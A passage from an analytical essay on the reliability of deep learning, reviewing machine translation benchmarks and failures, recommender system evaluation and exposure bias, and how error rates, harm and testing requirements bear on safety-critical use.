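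Yonatan Belinkov and Yonatan Bisk tested misspellings in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (2018). They took transcripts of talks in French, German and Czech and swapped two neighbouring letters inside each longer word. People can usually still read such text, though more slowly. On German, the BLEU scores of three translation systems fell from between 30 and 35 to between 3 and 9. When the researchers instead inserted real mistakes collected from people's writing, the scores fell to between about 11 and 14. Training a network on scrambled text helped it translate text scrambled in the same way, but helped much less with people's real mistakes.

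Large language models have greatly reduced the first weakness. In the 2025 competition described below, human raters gave the best English to Ukrainian system 91 out of 100 on news, 90 on social media posts, 87 on speech and 95 on fiction. These ratings aren't comparable with BLEU, but they show no drop like the fall from 31 to 3. The competition left out law and medicine because the organisers chose subjects that raters could judge without expertise. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026), who built the Last Translation Benchmark, say language models have partly solved two more of Koehn and Knowles's problems, long inputs and the dependence on parallel text.

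Progress on damaged input is less complete. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that leading systems still struggle with non-standard input, specialised terms and, in some languages, grammatical gender. Speech was the hardest material to translate in their competition, probably because the systems worked from Whisper transcripts that contained errors. For English to Russian, the best system scored 77 on speech and 84 on news.

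### Tests that became too easy

WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, runs a yearly competition in which people rate the entries. By 2024 its texts had become easy for the leading systems. *Generating Difficult-to-Translate Texts* (Zouhar, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested five systems on a hundred English texts from that year's competition, and they averaged between 86 and 92 out of 100 on automatic measures. A language model then made each text harder by rewriting it up to ten times, guided by the errors of a particular translation system. For example, "Another one has been found!" became "Another rabbit hole of lies was found!" Scores for the targeted systems dropped to between 67 and 77, though the texts also became less natural. The researchers generated hard texts because there were too few natural ones to collect, which is a point in the defenders' favour.

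The WMT25 organisers subtitled their report "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets". They used a model to predict how well texts would translate, and kept the news articles, posts and speech with the lowest predicted quality. Sixty systems took part, and people rated the stronger ones in 16 language pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, finishing in the top group in 14 pairs, but it scored below 80 in several, including English to Italian.

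A different system, Shy-hunyuan-MT, had the best automatic scores in nearly every language pair but did considerably worse with human raters, perhaps because its developers had trained it to score well on similar metrics.

WMT (2026) planned to have human raters at WMT26 compare several translations of the same text and rate every entry except obvious outliers. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that looks much more like real work. It includes software strings and social media threads, and many texts come with the original video or a screenshot for raters to judge the translation against. Ten language pairs had no human reference, so Kanojia's team built substitutes by choosing among the outputs of seven models. Raters put the substitute level with the strongest competitors where the method had picked a leading model's output, but elsewhere it trailed them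 by up to 17 points.

The tests may still not be hard enough. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports that standard human ratings could not distinguish among seven of the eight systems it studied. A tie near the top of the scale means that raters found few differences on the material tested, but the systems could still differ a lot on other material, as D'Amour's equally accurate image recognisers did.

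### Whether machines now beat the human reference

In November 2026 Kim, Park and Kim published a paper whose subtitle announces that human references "are no longer the best translation". The evidence in Kim, Park and Kim (2026), *REBEAL*, comes from WMT competitions between 2022 and 2024 in which professionals marked errors in the human reference along with those in the machine output. In 2022 and 2023 a human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs. In 2024 none did:

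| Language pair, 2024 | Rank of the human reference |
|---|---|
| English to German (two references) | 6th and 9th of 19 |
| English to Spanish | 8th of 15 |
| Japanese to Chinese | 2nd of 15 |

Three pairs, all between widely used languages, are weak support for such a general subtitle, and the data stop in 2024. The WMT25 results were more mixed. Human references finished in the top group in six of the 15 language pairs that included them. They were alone in that group for English into Egyptian Arabic, Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese, and for Japanese into Chinese, where they had come second a year earlier. They ranked only around tenth for English into Chinese and Czech into German.

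The harder texts of 2025 may have favoured human translators, or the organisers may have hired better ones for some languages. A reference is one professional's version, and Kocmi and colleagues point out that it does not always get the checking that a sworn or published translation would. Kim and colleagues found marked errors in 19% to 87% of the passages in a reference, depending on the language pair. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), which ranks the WMT26 entries with an automatic metric, gives a further hint that human translations vary in quality. Translations that people made by correcting machine output had an average rank of 1.3, compared with 13.3 for those written from scratch. That may only show that the metric favours polished text, and the paper leaves the question to human raters.

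The best systems now match or beat an ordinary professional draft in many pairs of languages with plentiful training data. This is strong evidence against the claim that deep learning is unfit for narrow products. It is weaker evidence that these systems are reliable on unfamiliar input, because a system can beat a translator on average by making fewer small mistakes while still making errors that no translator would.

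### The Last Translation Benchmark

The Last Translation Benchmark is a collection of such errors. Zouhar and colleagues gathered it between May and September 2026 from 307 contributors at 207 institutions. The first version has 3,456 inputs in 109 languages. Nearly all are short texts, averaging 20 words, and the rest are images, recordings and videos.

A contributor starts with an input and a correct human translation. The website shows how up to ten systems translate the input, and the contributor writes one or more verification rules, each describing a specific mistake that a good translation must avoid. A language model checks every translation against every rule. The website accepts the input only if the human translation passes and at most two of the machine translations do. Another contributor who knows both languages then reviews the input and checks that an expert translator could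 reasonably have got it right.

One of the inputs to be translated into Czech is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record". The usual Czech word for a nurse is *sestra*, which also means "sister" and is feminine. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used it, although nurses who share a men's record must be men. The human translator wrote *zdravotníci*, a masculine word for health workers. The verification rule is only that the word for "nurse" should not be *sestra* or anything else that implies a woman.

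The rules are there because general-purpose scoring misses such errors. A language model that does not notice the nurses' sex when translating will probably not notice it when marking either. Once a rule tells it what to look for, the check is easy. Zouhar's team tested 29 models on 911 of the hardest and most varied texts, using six different models as checkers:

| Translator | Texts that passed every rule (range across the six checkers) |
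|---|---|
| Human translation | 90.0–99.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.3–43.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.2–36.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 15.4–23.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 11.8–18.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 10.9–16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.5–9.5% |
| Google Translate | 1.1–3.7% |

These are not error rates for ordinary use, because an input could enter the collection only if most systems had already failed on it, and the 911 texts were selected as the hardest of those. The human score is high for a similar reason, since the human translation had to pass. Zouhar and colleagues call the benchmark "a stress test rather than an estimate of typical translation quality". Even though contributors were trying to cause failures, they made about ten attempts for each valid example.

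The rows for GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi K3 are more informative. Contributors never saw these models' translations, so nobody chose texts specifically to defeat them, yet both failed on more than three quarters of the texts. Different companies' systems evidently share many of the same weaknesses, so a vote among them would not reliably catch the mistake about the nurses.

Twenty-two bilingual people rated translations of 317 of the inputs, first without the rules and then with them. Without the rules, the human translations averaged 81.4 out of 100 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's averaged 77.0. With the rules in view, the human average rose to 90.8 and Gemini's fell to 68.1. Some of the errors must therefore be easy to overlook, or seem minor until someone points them out. That makes them less serious in a chat with a friend but more serious in a contract.

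Zouhar and his co-authors note that the public still regards machine translation as unreliable despite its excellent scores, possibly because one critical failure is enough to break a user's trust. For example, if one sentence in 500 contained a serious error, and errors were independent, the system would translate 99.8% of sentences without a serious error, but a person who read 500 sentences would have a 63% chance of meeting at least one.

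### Languages with less text

Failures are easy to find in languages with less training text. The table gives average human ratings from WMT25. Raters differed between languages, so only ratings in the same row can be compared fairly.

| Language pair | Human reference | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech to Ukrainian | 90.1 | 92.9 | 92.1 | 89.1 |
| English to Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
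| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | 72.2 | 53.0 |
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 68.0 | 47.8 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 60.6 | 77.0 | 55.7 |

The three systems translate from Czech to Ukrainian about equally well, but they differ greatly for Icelandic, where none comes close to the human translator. Scarcity of text does not always mean poor translation, though. Gemini did better than the human reference in Bhojpuri, a language of India and Nepal with far less online material than Czech.

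Maasai, spoken in Kenya and Tanzania, was the worst case. Gemini's translations averaged 9.8 out of 100, and Kocmi and colleagues judged machine output in the language largely unusable, noting that systems often wrote Swahili instead. The exact scores are hard to interpret, however, because the human reference got only 9.6 and the four raters barely agreed (a correlation of 0.17).

Translation systems often fail by slipping into a better-known neighbouring language. When asked for Egyptian Arabic, many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal language of news and books. Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first for Egyptian Arabic on automatic scores, but human raters gave it 3.2 out of 100. Kanojia and colleagues found the same problem when using learned metrics to choose the best of many candidate translations. For 63 of 198 documents meant to be in Belarusian, the metrics picked a translation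 in Ukrainian or Russian. For Kazakh, they picked the wrong language for 54 of 198, nearly always Russian, which is unrelated to Kazakh but has far more training data.

This is brittleness in the critics' original sense. Where training data are thin, the system substitutes something similar, and the software that should catch the error was trained with the same gap. The fix can be simple once someone notices the problem. Kanojia's team added a penalty for text in the wrong language, and the problem disappeared from their selected translations. But their language detector mistook some correct Indonesian for Malay, so the penalty also fell on some good translations.

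### Unfamiliar input, missed context and culture

Most failures in the Last Translation Benchmark differ from those of 2017. Well over half of its non-English entries are in languages with plenty of data. Two linguists listed what makes its inputs difficult, and a language model then labelled the whole collection, often giving one input several labels. Metaphor came up 1,082 times, cultural references 986 times and words with more than one meaning 946 times, but "rare word" came up only twice.

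There is other evidence that unusual vocabulary is no longer the main difficulty. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025) used human ratings from WMT24 to test how well simple features of a text predict the quality of its translation. Neither text length nor word rarity predicted much. Their correlations with difficulty were 0.121 and −0.040 respectively, so texts with rarer words were, if anything, very slightly easier.

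Many of the benchmark's inputs contain only language that a system has seen countless times. The Italian question "Come si dice formaggio in inglese?" asks how to say *formaggio* in English. Most systems translated it as "How do you say cheese in English?", which includes the answer in the question. In a Korean dialogue, a shopkeeper politely calls an elderly customer "grandmother", as is normal in Korean. Most systems kept "grandmother" in English, which makes the two seem related. Each word's usual translation is wrong in these sentences, though it is correct in most others. This resembles Geirhos's account of shortcuts, which are rules that work as long as conditions stay normal. For example, "nurse" nearly always becomes *sestra* in Czech, so a system can do very well without checking who the nurses are.

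Some inputs are unfamiliar in the ordinary sense. Several systems literally translated *mon pain* ("my bread"), recent French slang for a crush. One system translated "What's your name?" from Sandawe, a Tanzanian language with very little written text, into Arabic as "Have you seen the rabbit?" Other inputs are just hard. One asks for the English sentence "Thr r nl 4 lft" to be translated into German without vowels. Claude Haiku 4.5 understood the sentence, which is rather impressive given the 2018 results, but failed to remove all the vowels from its German, which might take a good human translator a few tries as well.

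Zouhar and colleagues gave language models the verification rules before translation, and the average pass rate rose from 7.3% to 89.8%. When the models had to write their own rules first, it rose only to 13.0%. The models may usually be able to translate correctly but miss the context that makes a sentence difficult, or they may lack the knowledge to translate it. The experiment can't separate these explanations because many rules give away the answer. A rule that explains a Greek idiom helps a model that overlooked the idiom as much as one that never learned it. A hint that pointed to the difficult phrase without explaining it would be a better test.

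Odd input also still matters. In *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty*, Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues (2026) replaced words in 200 English texts, using a program that searched for the changes most likely to make translation harder. The average quality of translations into five languages fell from 0.93 to 0.82 on a learned metric, compared with 0.88 for simple paraphrases, and human raters confirmed that the translations were worse. The altered texts were somewhat less natural than the originals but mostly still readable. One was "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today." Because the program selected changes for difficulty, the drop cannot be attributed to oddness alone.

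On balance, unfamiliar input explains much of what goes wrong in Maasai or Kazakh, while in Czech, Italian or Korean most of the failures people have collected come from context and culture. This distinction depends on whether "input" means the words or the situation they describe. Every word in the sentence about the nurses is common, but two male nurses sharing a sprint record is an unusual situation. Marcus's school bus on its side in the snow was also a familiar object in an unusual situation, so he could fairly count the nurses as another example. Dietterich could reply that the systems of 2017 failed on whole subjects, whereas contributors now have to search for single sentences that fail. Both points are right, and a user who cannot read Czech still has no way to tell which sentence is mistranslated.

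## Recommendation: success on a forgiving and self-made test

Nobody can check a list of suggested films for errors the way a bilingual reader can check a translation, because no correct list exists. Companies judge their recommenders by what users do with the suggestions, and users can only react to suggestions that a recommender has already chosen.

### From catalogue to screen

An online shop may sell millions of products, too many to score with its best model every time someone opens the app, so it chooses what to recommend in stages. A fast, rough method picks a few hundred candidates, and fixed rules remove those that are out of stock. A slower model then predicts how likely the user is to click on or buy each remaining item, or to keep watching it on a video service. The system sorts the items by a combination of these predictions and shows the top few. It logs what the user clicks,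 skips and buys, and engineers train the next version on that log.

For years a standard way to make the predictions was matrix factorisation, which is not deep learning. It gives each user and each item a short row of numbers and multiplies them pair by pair:

score = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₖvₖ

where the u's belong to the user and the v's to the item. Nobody decides what the numbers stand for. Training adjusts them until the items that people chose get high scores, and one of the numbers might end up tracking how violent a film is. A user with 0.9 in that place and a film with 0.8 then add 0.72 to the score, while a user with −0.9 takes the same amount away. Deep networks can combine the numbers in more complicated ways. They can also take in other information, such as the time of day or the order in which someone watched things.

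### Scoring without an answer key

Engineers can test a recommender offline, on old logs, for example by hiding the last film each user watched and counting how often the model puts it among its top ten suggestions. This is quick, and no user has to put up with a bad model. The alternative is an A/B test, a randomised experiment in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one.

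Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, describe an A/B test on 8.6 million subscribers at Netflix, where they worked, over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it stood at the start, and the other received every update the company released. The updates raised viewing time by 0.37% and the number of different titles people played by 1.2%. People watched about 97 billion hours of Netflix in the first half of 2026, so a 0.37% gain across the whole service would be roughly 360 million hours.

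That experiment measured two months of improvements. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) estimates what the whole recommender is worth. It uses a statistical model of the choices of two million American subscribers to calculate how engagement, the chance that a user watches anything on a given day, would change if Netflix used a simpler recommender.

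| Recommender | Estimated engagement (current system = 100) |
|---|---|
| Current system | 100 |
| Matrix factorisation, which Netflix used about ten years earlier | 96 |
| The most popular titles for everyone | 88 |
| Titles picked at random | 84 |

These are estimates, but the researchers checked the model against a separate experiment that made some kinds of title more prominent. The model's predictions of how viewing would shift had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual shifts.

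The last row is surprising, because Aridor and colleagues attribute about 80% of viewing on Netflix to recommendations. A speech recogniser that output random words would lose all its users, but a random recommender would keep most of its viewing, at least for a while. Users who get poor suggestions can search, settle for a film they like less, or go on with a series they have already started. (The row of half-watched titles stayed the same in all these calculations.)

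### Exposure bias

Offline tests have a further weakness, which a small example can show. Suppose a service has been recommending a thriller to 900 users and a documentary to 100 others, chosen at random:

| | Thriller | Documentary |
|---|---|---|
| Users who saw the suggestion | 900 | 100 |
| Users who watched the film | 270 | 50 |
| Share of all recorded views | 84% | 16% |
| Views per 100 suggestions | 30 | 50 |

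An engineer compares two new models on this log. Model X recommends the thriller to everybody, and model Y the documentary. If the offline test measures the share of recorded views that each model would have predicted, X scores 84% and Y scores 16%. In an A/B test with 1,000 users each, X would get about 300 views and Y about 500. The offline test ranks them in the wrong order because models score higher for imitating the old recommender.

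This is exposure bias, the skew that arises because users can react only to items the system shows them. The engineer in the example could correct it by dividing views by suggestions, as in the last row. That works only because the old recommender showed the documentary to some users at random. If it had shown the documentary to nobody, the engineer would have no data to work with. The figure of 50 would be far too high for everyone else if the recommender had shown the documentary only to 100 people known to love documentaries.

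The bias also affects training. A user with no recorded view of a film may have disliked the look of it or never come across it. If a model overrates a film, the service shows it, people skip it and the next round of training lowers its score. But the service doesn't show films that the model underrates, so it collects no evidence to correct those mistakes.

Netflix's engineers ran into the problem when they adopted deep learning. Steck, Baltrunas and colleagues (2021) report in *Deep learning for recommender systems* that large offline gains sometimes vanished in A/B tests and occasionally turned into losses. The engineers reduced the bias by adding a little randomness to the recommendations, which made the log more representative, and by also training on films that people had found through search. *150 successful machine learning models* (2019), which summarises experience at the travel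 site Booking.com, likewise reports that a better model does not necessarily bring better business results.

A Spotify experiment from May 2026 links exposure bias to brittleness. In *Causal Representation Learning for Generalisable Recommendation*, Felekis, O'Riordan and colleagues (2026) point out that a music ranker learns from songs that an earlier system selected but has to score a much broader set in use, so it routinely gets unfamiliar inputs. It can also learn shortcuts. Suppose the old system happened to play songs with long titles mostly to people who finish nearly every song. The new model may learn that long titles make people finish songs, and would then score those songs too highly for other listeners.

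The researchers added a second network to the training process. It learns to match the main model's internal description of a song to the listener who heard it, and training penalises the main model whenever the second network succeeds. The main model still receives information about the listener as a separate input, so it gains less by encoding that information in its description of the song.

They first tried this on video data with simulated clicks and a planted shortcut. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen clicked video above a randomly chosen unclicked one (random guessing scores 0.5). When the shortcut stopped working, the ordinary model's AUC fell from 0.725 to 0.691, while the new model's went from 0.722 to 0.721.

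Then they ran an A/B test on Spotify's personalised playlists with millions of users. The two versions had performed about equally well offline, but in use the new one increased songs streamed by 0.75% and listening time by 0.50%, and reduced skips by 0.61%. D'Amour's fifty image recognisers had likewise performed similarly on familiar data and differed elsewhere. An A/B test cannot confirm why the new version did better, but exposure bias had probably been making a mature product somewhat worse all along. The gains were of the same order as those from Spotify's last complete rebuild of the ranker. They were still below 1%, so the service had worked well despite any brittleness in the old model.

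### Shifting tastes

Marcus's worry that deep learning presumes a stable world applies more to recommenders than to speech recognition or translation, because the goods people want can change overnight, while spoken English changes little in a week.

Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *ELBO_TDS*, studied this on a large shopping platform. In their example, hardly anyone buys a luxury item at full price, but sales jump on the day of a promotion, and a model trained on the previous day's data gets its predictions wrong. Platforms usually respond by training the model on new data every day or every hour, but the model may then treat the promotion as permanent and stop reflecting what people normally want.

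The researchers found that most of their data fluctuated from day to day without drifting very far over time, and they built their method on this stability. For each training record, the program makes copies in which it slightly changes figures such as an item's recent click rate, hides parts of the user's history and blanks out some categories. Training then pushes the model to represent all the copies in nearly the same way, while keeping enough detail to reconstruct the original record. The aim is for the model to ignore passing fluctuations but retain lasting habits, such as a user always buying the newest phone.

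In a two-week A/B test, this raised the value of sales per user by 2.33% compared with the same system under ordinary frequent retraining. The test period included a major promotion. When it began, the ordinary model's accuracy dropped sharply, while the new model's stayed much steadier and recovered sooner. The gain might have been smaller without the promotion. The drop shows how easily drift can reduce a model's accuracy, since the platform was continually retraining this one and promotions are a normal part of its business.

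The change in early 2020 was bigger, and nobody had planned it. Before the pandemic, phone cases, phone chargers and Lego were regularly among Amazon's ten most common searches. They dropped out within days, and by the week of 12 April every item on the list was something like toilet paper, face masks or hand sanitiser, according to Heaven's *Our weird behavior during the pandemic is messing with AI models*. The World Economic Forum (2020) listed content recommenders among the AI systems that were no longer working as they should.

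The best-documented case among recommenders is Stitch Fix, an American company that picks clothes for customers and sends them. Its software suggests items to human stylists, who make the final choice. *A.I. algorithms had to change when COVID-19 changed consumer behavior* (Pressman, 2020) reports that sales of leggings, yoga pants and similar clothes rose by 350% in a quarter as customers began working from home. The algorithms had learned from people who dressed for the office, so for a time the service stayed reliable because the stylists anticipated the new tastes themselves.

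None of these accounts gives a figure for how much accuracy the recommenders lost, and some of the odd behaviour may not have been a failure. *New Behaviors Derail Old Training* mentions that Amazon's recommender, which normally favours goods that Amazon ships itself, seemed to be promoting sellers who did their own shipping. Amazon's warehouses were overloaded, so this was arguably what customers needed.

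Netflix has a less visible version of the same problem every day. Steck and colleagues found that one of their models ranked titles far better offline when they gave it the exact time of each viewing rather than a category such as the day of the week. But the time at which it makes a recommendation is always later than any time in its training data, so it always extrapolates on this input. Steck's team did not know how far ahead it could extrapolate successfully, and they retrained such models regularly so that they never had to extrapolate far.

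### How much of the success belongs to deep learning

Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, checked whether published deep learning methods improved on older recommenders. They collected 18 such methods from leading conferences between 2015 and 2018, but could reproduce the results of only seven using the original code and data. After carefully tuning the settings of simple methods, such as recommending items that the same people tend to choose, they found that these often outperformed six of the seven.

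One of the six was neural collaborative filtering, which other researchers were using as a standard of comparison. The table gives the percentage of hidden items that each method placed in its top ten:

| Method | Films (MovieLens) | Pinterest |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular items for everyone | 45.3% | 27.4% |
| Items similar to the user's earlier choices | 66.0% | 87.4% |
| Neural collaborative filtering | 71.2% | 87.2% |
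| SLIM, a linear method | 71.6% | Not tested |

The network clearly beat the similarity method on films but not on Pinterest, and SLIM, a linear method from 2011, was slightly better than the network on films. For another network, the published test data contained a suspiciously large share of popular films. When the researchers split the data at random, as the original paper had described, this network did worse than a list of the most popular films. The seventh method, a network called Mult-VAE, consistently beat the simple methods by 10–20%, but its advantage over a well-tuned SLIM was at most 5% and disappeared on some measures.

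The main cause was unfair comparison. Researchers had tuned their own networks but left the older methods on poor settings, or had compared a new network only with other networks. A larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found that simple methods could beat 11 of the 12 neural methods that could be reproduced. *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models* (2025) found that reproducibility has improved, but that researchers still compare new models with badly tuned old ones.

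Companies had similar disappointments at first. Airbnb's first neural network for ranking search results, with a single hidden layer of 32 units, made no difference to bookings, according to *Applying deep learning to Airbnb search* (2019). Later versions did so well that the company counted the move to neural networks among its most valuable uses of machine learning. At Netflix, deep learning was no better than well-tuned simple methods when both used only the record of who had watched what. It did better once Steck's team added other information, such as time, and it eventually brought large improvements in A/B tests as well.

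This probably explains why the academic and industrial results differ. Public datasets often contain little more than users, items and choices, and a simple method can extract most of what is useful in them. A company has much richer data, which a deep network can combine without engineers specifying every combination by hand.

In the Netflix estimates, which are rough, moving from a list of popular titles to the current system raises engagement from 88 to 100. Matrix factorisation accounts for 8 of those 12 points, so about two thirds of the benefit of personalisation was available without deep learning. The remaining 4 points reflect ten years of improvements of every kind, including better data. They are still valuable, and Aridor and colleagues compare their economic effect to that of an earlier advance that Netflix had valued at more than $1 billion. In translation, deep learning replaced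 a method that was plainly worse, and Dietterich could fairly cite the result as a victory. But recommendation already worked quite well, so its success is weaker evidence for deep learning in particular.

### Engagement and benefit

All these figures measure what people clicked, watched or bought, not whether the recommendations served them well. The difference has been studied most closely on Twitter. In 2023 its ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would reply to a tweet or stay on it for at least two minutes.

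Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared the choices of Twitter's ranking algorithm with what users said they wanted. For each of 806 American users, they collected the first ten tweets in the ranked timeline and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then rated their 20 tweets in random order. Because the same people judged both sets, differences between users could not explain the results.

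Users wanted the algorithm's tweets only slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, and they wanted its political tweets less, by 0.18. (A standard deviation measures how much ratings typically vary, so both differences are small.) The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. But in Twitter's own experiments, people had spent more time on the platform with the ranked timeline. On political tweets, then, the algorithm held people's attention well but was somewhat worse than no algorithm at giving them what they said they wanted.

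Asking users solves only part of the problem. When Milli's team re-ranked the same tweets by stated preference, anger and hostility fell, but mainly because tweets from the other political side disappeared. Hostile tweets about the other side were as common as before. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the study measured only their immediate reactions. Longer experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect of ranking on hostility between political camps.

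The 2025 Netflix experiment is newer, and its results are milder. Users who received the updates finished 1.3% more titles and gave 0.57% more positive ratings, so they found more that they liked. But they also started more things they didn't like. The share of plays that lasted at least half an hour fell slightly, as did the share that earned a positive rating. Aridor and colleagues suggest that better recommendations led users to extra viewing of marginal value, but they could not establish whether the typical choice had become better or worse. Zielnicki's team also declined to make precise claims about how much users benefit.

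None of this is brittleness, because a model that accurately predicts which tweets will make someone angry enough to reply is doing its task reliably on familiar inputs. The fault lies in the choice of task. Steck and colleagues warn that a deep network can make this fault worse, because it will fit the wrong target more accurately than a simple model would, and its recommendations may then move further from what users value in the long run.

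### Errors that nobody notices

The defenders' best evidence from recommendation is the A/B test. It tries a recommender on millions of people in ordinary use, with whatever unfamiliar inputs turn up, while speech and translation researchers mostly rely on benchmarks, which may not resemble ordinary use. If a new recommender failed badly on a common kind of user or item, clicks and viewing would probably drop, and the company could withdraw it within days.

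But an A/B test compares two recommenders with each other, not with the best possible suggestions. If both overlook the same film, the test cannot reveal the mistake. The Netflix updates mainly helped moderately popular titles. The least popular half of the catalogue gained almost nothing, because those titles have too few viewers for the system to learn who would enjoy them. Aridor and colleagues describe how recommenders generally tend to suggest popular titles when their information about a lesser-known one is weak. This is failure at the edge of the training distribution, much as Marcus described, but in a very mild form. The viewer gets a popular film instead of an obscure one they would have loved, and never finds out, though the obscure film's director is harmed more.

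Even the visible errors do little harm. On the shopping platform that Zhu's team studied, users clicked on about 11% of the items in the data and bought about 0.2%. Marcus allowed that 80% accuracy might be enough for recommendation, but a recommender can be useful even at 5%, whereas a translator that got 5% of sentences right would be useless. If each suggestion independently has a 5% chance of appealing to a user, a screen of 25 suggestions will contain at least one appealing title with probability 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72%.

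Recommenders are therefore reliable in the sense that matters to most of their users, who nearly always find something acceptable. For this application, that refutes claim (b), that deep learning is unfit for narrow products. It is much weaker evidence against claim (a), that the models fail on unfamiliar inputs, because a recommender can fail on a great many such inputs without anyone noticing. The Spotify and shopping experiments are better evidence on claim (a). In both, engineers made a model less sensitive to unfamiliar conditions and got a measurable gain, which suggests that the original, successful product had been somewhat brittle.

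## How to weigh success against failure

A recommender can be wrong 95% of the time and still please its users, but no regulator would accept a driverless car that crashed on 1% of its trips. An error rate means little without some idea of how much harm the errors do and how good the evidence for the rate is.

### What an error costs

The simplest way to bring in cost is to multiply:

expected cost per use = error rate × average harm per error

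Suppose a film service makes a poor suggestion 30% of the time, and each one wastes a cent's worth of the viewer's time. The expected cost is 0.30 × $0.01 = $0.003 per suggestion. If a medical system errs 0.1% of the time, but each error leads to $1,000 of further treatment, the expected cost is 0.001 × $1,000 = $1 per use. The medical system's expected cost per use is over 300 times higher, even though it errs 300 times less often.

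Marcus drew the same contrast when he accepted 80% accuracy for recommendation but not for medical diagnosis or driving, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. The acceptable accuracy also depends on the benefit of a right answer. If a tool saves its user $5 whenever it is right, and it is right 80% of the time, it is worth using as long as the average error costs less than $20. At 99.9% accuracy, that limit rises to just under $5,000.

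The average harm can be very hard to estimate. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that for AI agents, which carry out whole tasks by themselves, most failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. If 990 of 1,000 errors cost a cent each, nine cost $10 and one costs $10,000, the average is about $10.10. Someone who examined 100 of these errors at random would have a 90% chance of missing the worst one, and would then put the average at around ten cents.

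Expected cost also treats very different products as equal. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, score an agent's safety as

safety = 1 − (probability of breaking a rule × average severity of the breach)

where a minor breach has a severity of 0.25 and a serious one 1. An agent that does something disastrous in 1% of its tasks scores 0.99, and so does an agent that commits a minor breach in 4% of them. Few companies would be indifferent between the two. The researchers leave safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average can hide rare disasters, and treat any decline in it as a separate problem.

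They also point out that the harm depends on whether anybody checks the output before it takes effect. Programmers have widely adopted AI coding assistants despite their mistakes, because they can review the code. An agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant but would be unacceptable working alone.

### The standards for critical systems

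Industries where failures can kill people also limit how often serious failures may happen. In aviation, the limits range from about one failure in a thousand hours for minor systems to one in a billion hours for the most critical. A general industrial standard, IEC 61508, has a second scale for equipment that operates only occasionally, from one failure in ten uses to one in 10,000.

Lohn's complaint that image classifiers err too often for safety-critical work rests on a comparison with these limits. Even with five guesses per picture, the best classifiers of 2020 got more than 1% of ImageNet wrong, which put them at the lowest level of the per-use scale. For continuous use, the comparison looked far worse. A camera that takes ten pictures a second takes 36,000 an hour. To fail no more than once in 1,000 hours, a classifier could get only this share of them wrong:

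0.001 / 36,000 ≈ 0.00000003

An accuracy of 0.99999997 meets only the lowest aviation safety level that has a numerical requirement. The lowest level for cars is a thousand times stricter.

This calculation counts every misread picture as a failure of the whole system, which is usually wrong. A car's camera photographs the same pedestrian many times, and one missed frame does no harm if the car recognises the pedestrian a tenth of a second later. Suppose two systems each miss 1% of frames. In the first, the misses are independent, so the chance of missing the same pedestrian ten times in a row is 0.01¹⁰, which is practically zero. In the second, the misses all involve one pedestrian in a hundred, whom the system never recognises. Only the second system is likely to cause a collision, although both have the same error rate per picture.

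Lohn's figure is much too strict for random errors that come and go between frames, because the car can use other frames to correct them. Errors due to brittleness persist across frames, so the number of frames matters less than how often the car meets something it cannot recognise, such as a person in an unusual costume.

Lohn offered the comparison as a rough guide, and some of the standards he cites reject failure rates for software. The US military's system safety standard warns against estimating the probability of a software failure from historical data, and the aviation software standard says that software errors cannot be quantified in the way random hardware failures can. Metal parts wear out at unpredictable times, whereas a faulty program typically fails whenever a particular input triggers the fault. Its failure rate therefore depends on how often that input occurs, which can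 change even if the program does not.

### How much testing a low failure rate requires

Suppose a product fails with probability F on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is

(1 − F)ⁿ

If F is one in a million, the chance of three million clean trials is 0.999999³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. If F is higher, the chance is smaller still. So after three million clean trials, a tester can say with 95% confidence that F is no more than about one in a million. More generally, a run of n trials with no failures gives

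F ≤ 3/n, approximately

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is close to −3. A thousand trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%. If the tester sees one failure, the 3 becomes about 4.7, so showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 4.7 million trials.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, worked out what this means for driverless cars. They took as their benchmark the rates for American drivers in 2013, which were 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. The table shows how far the cars would have to drive, at 95% confidence:

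| What the test has to show | Miles for deaths | Miles for injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million |
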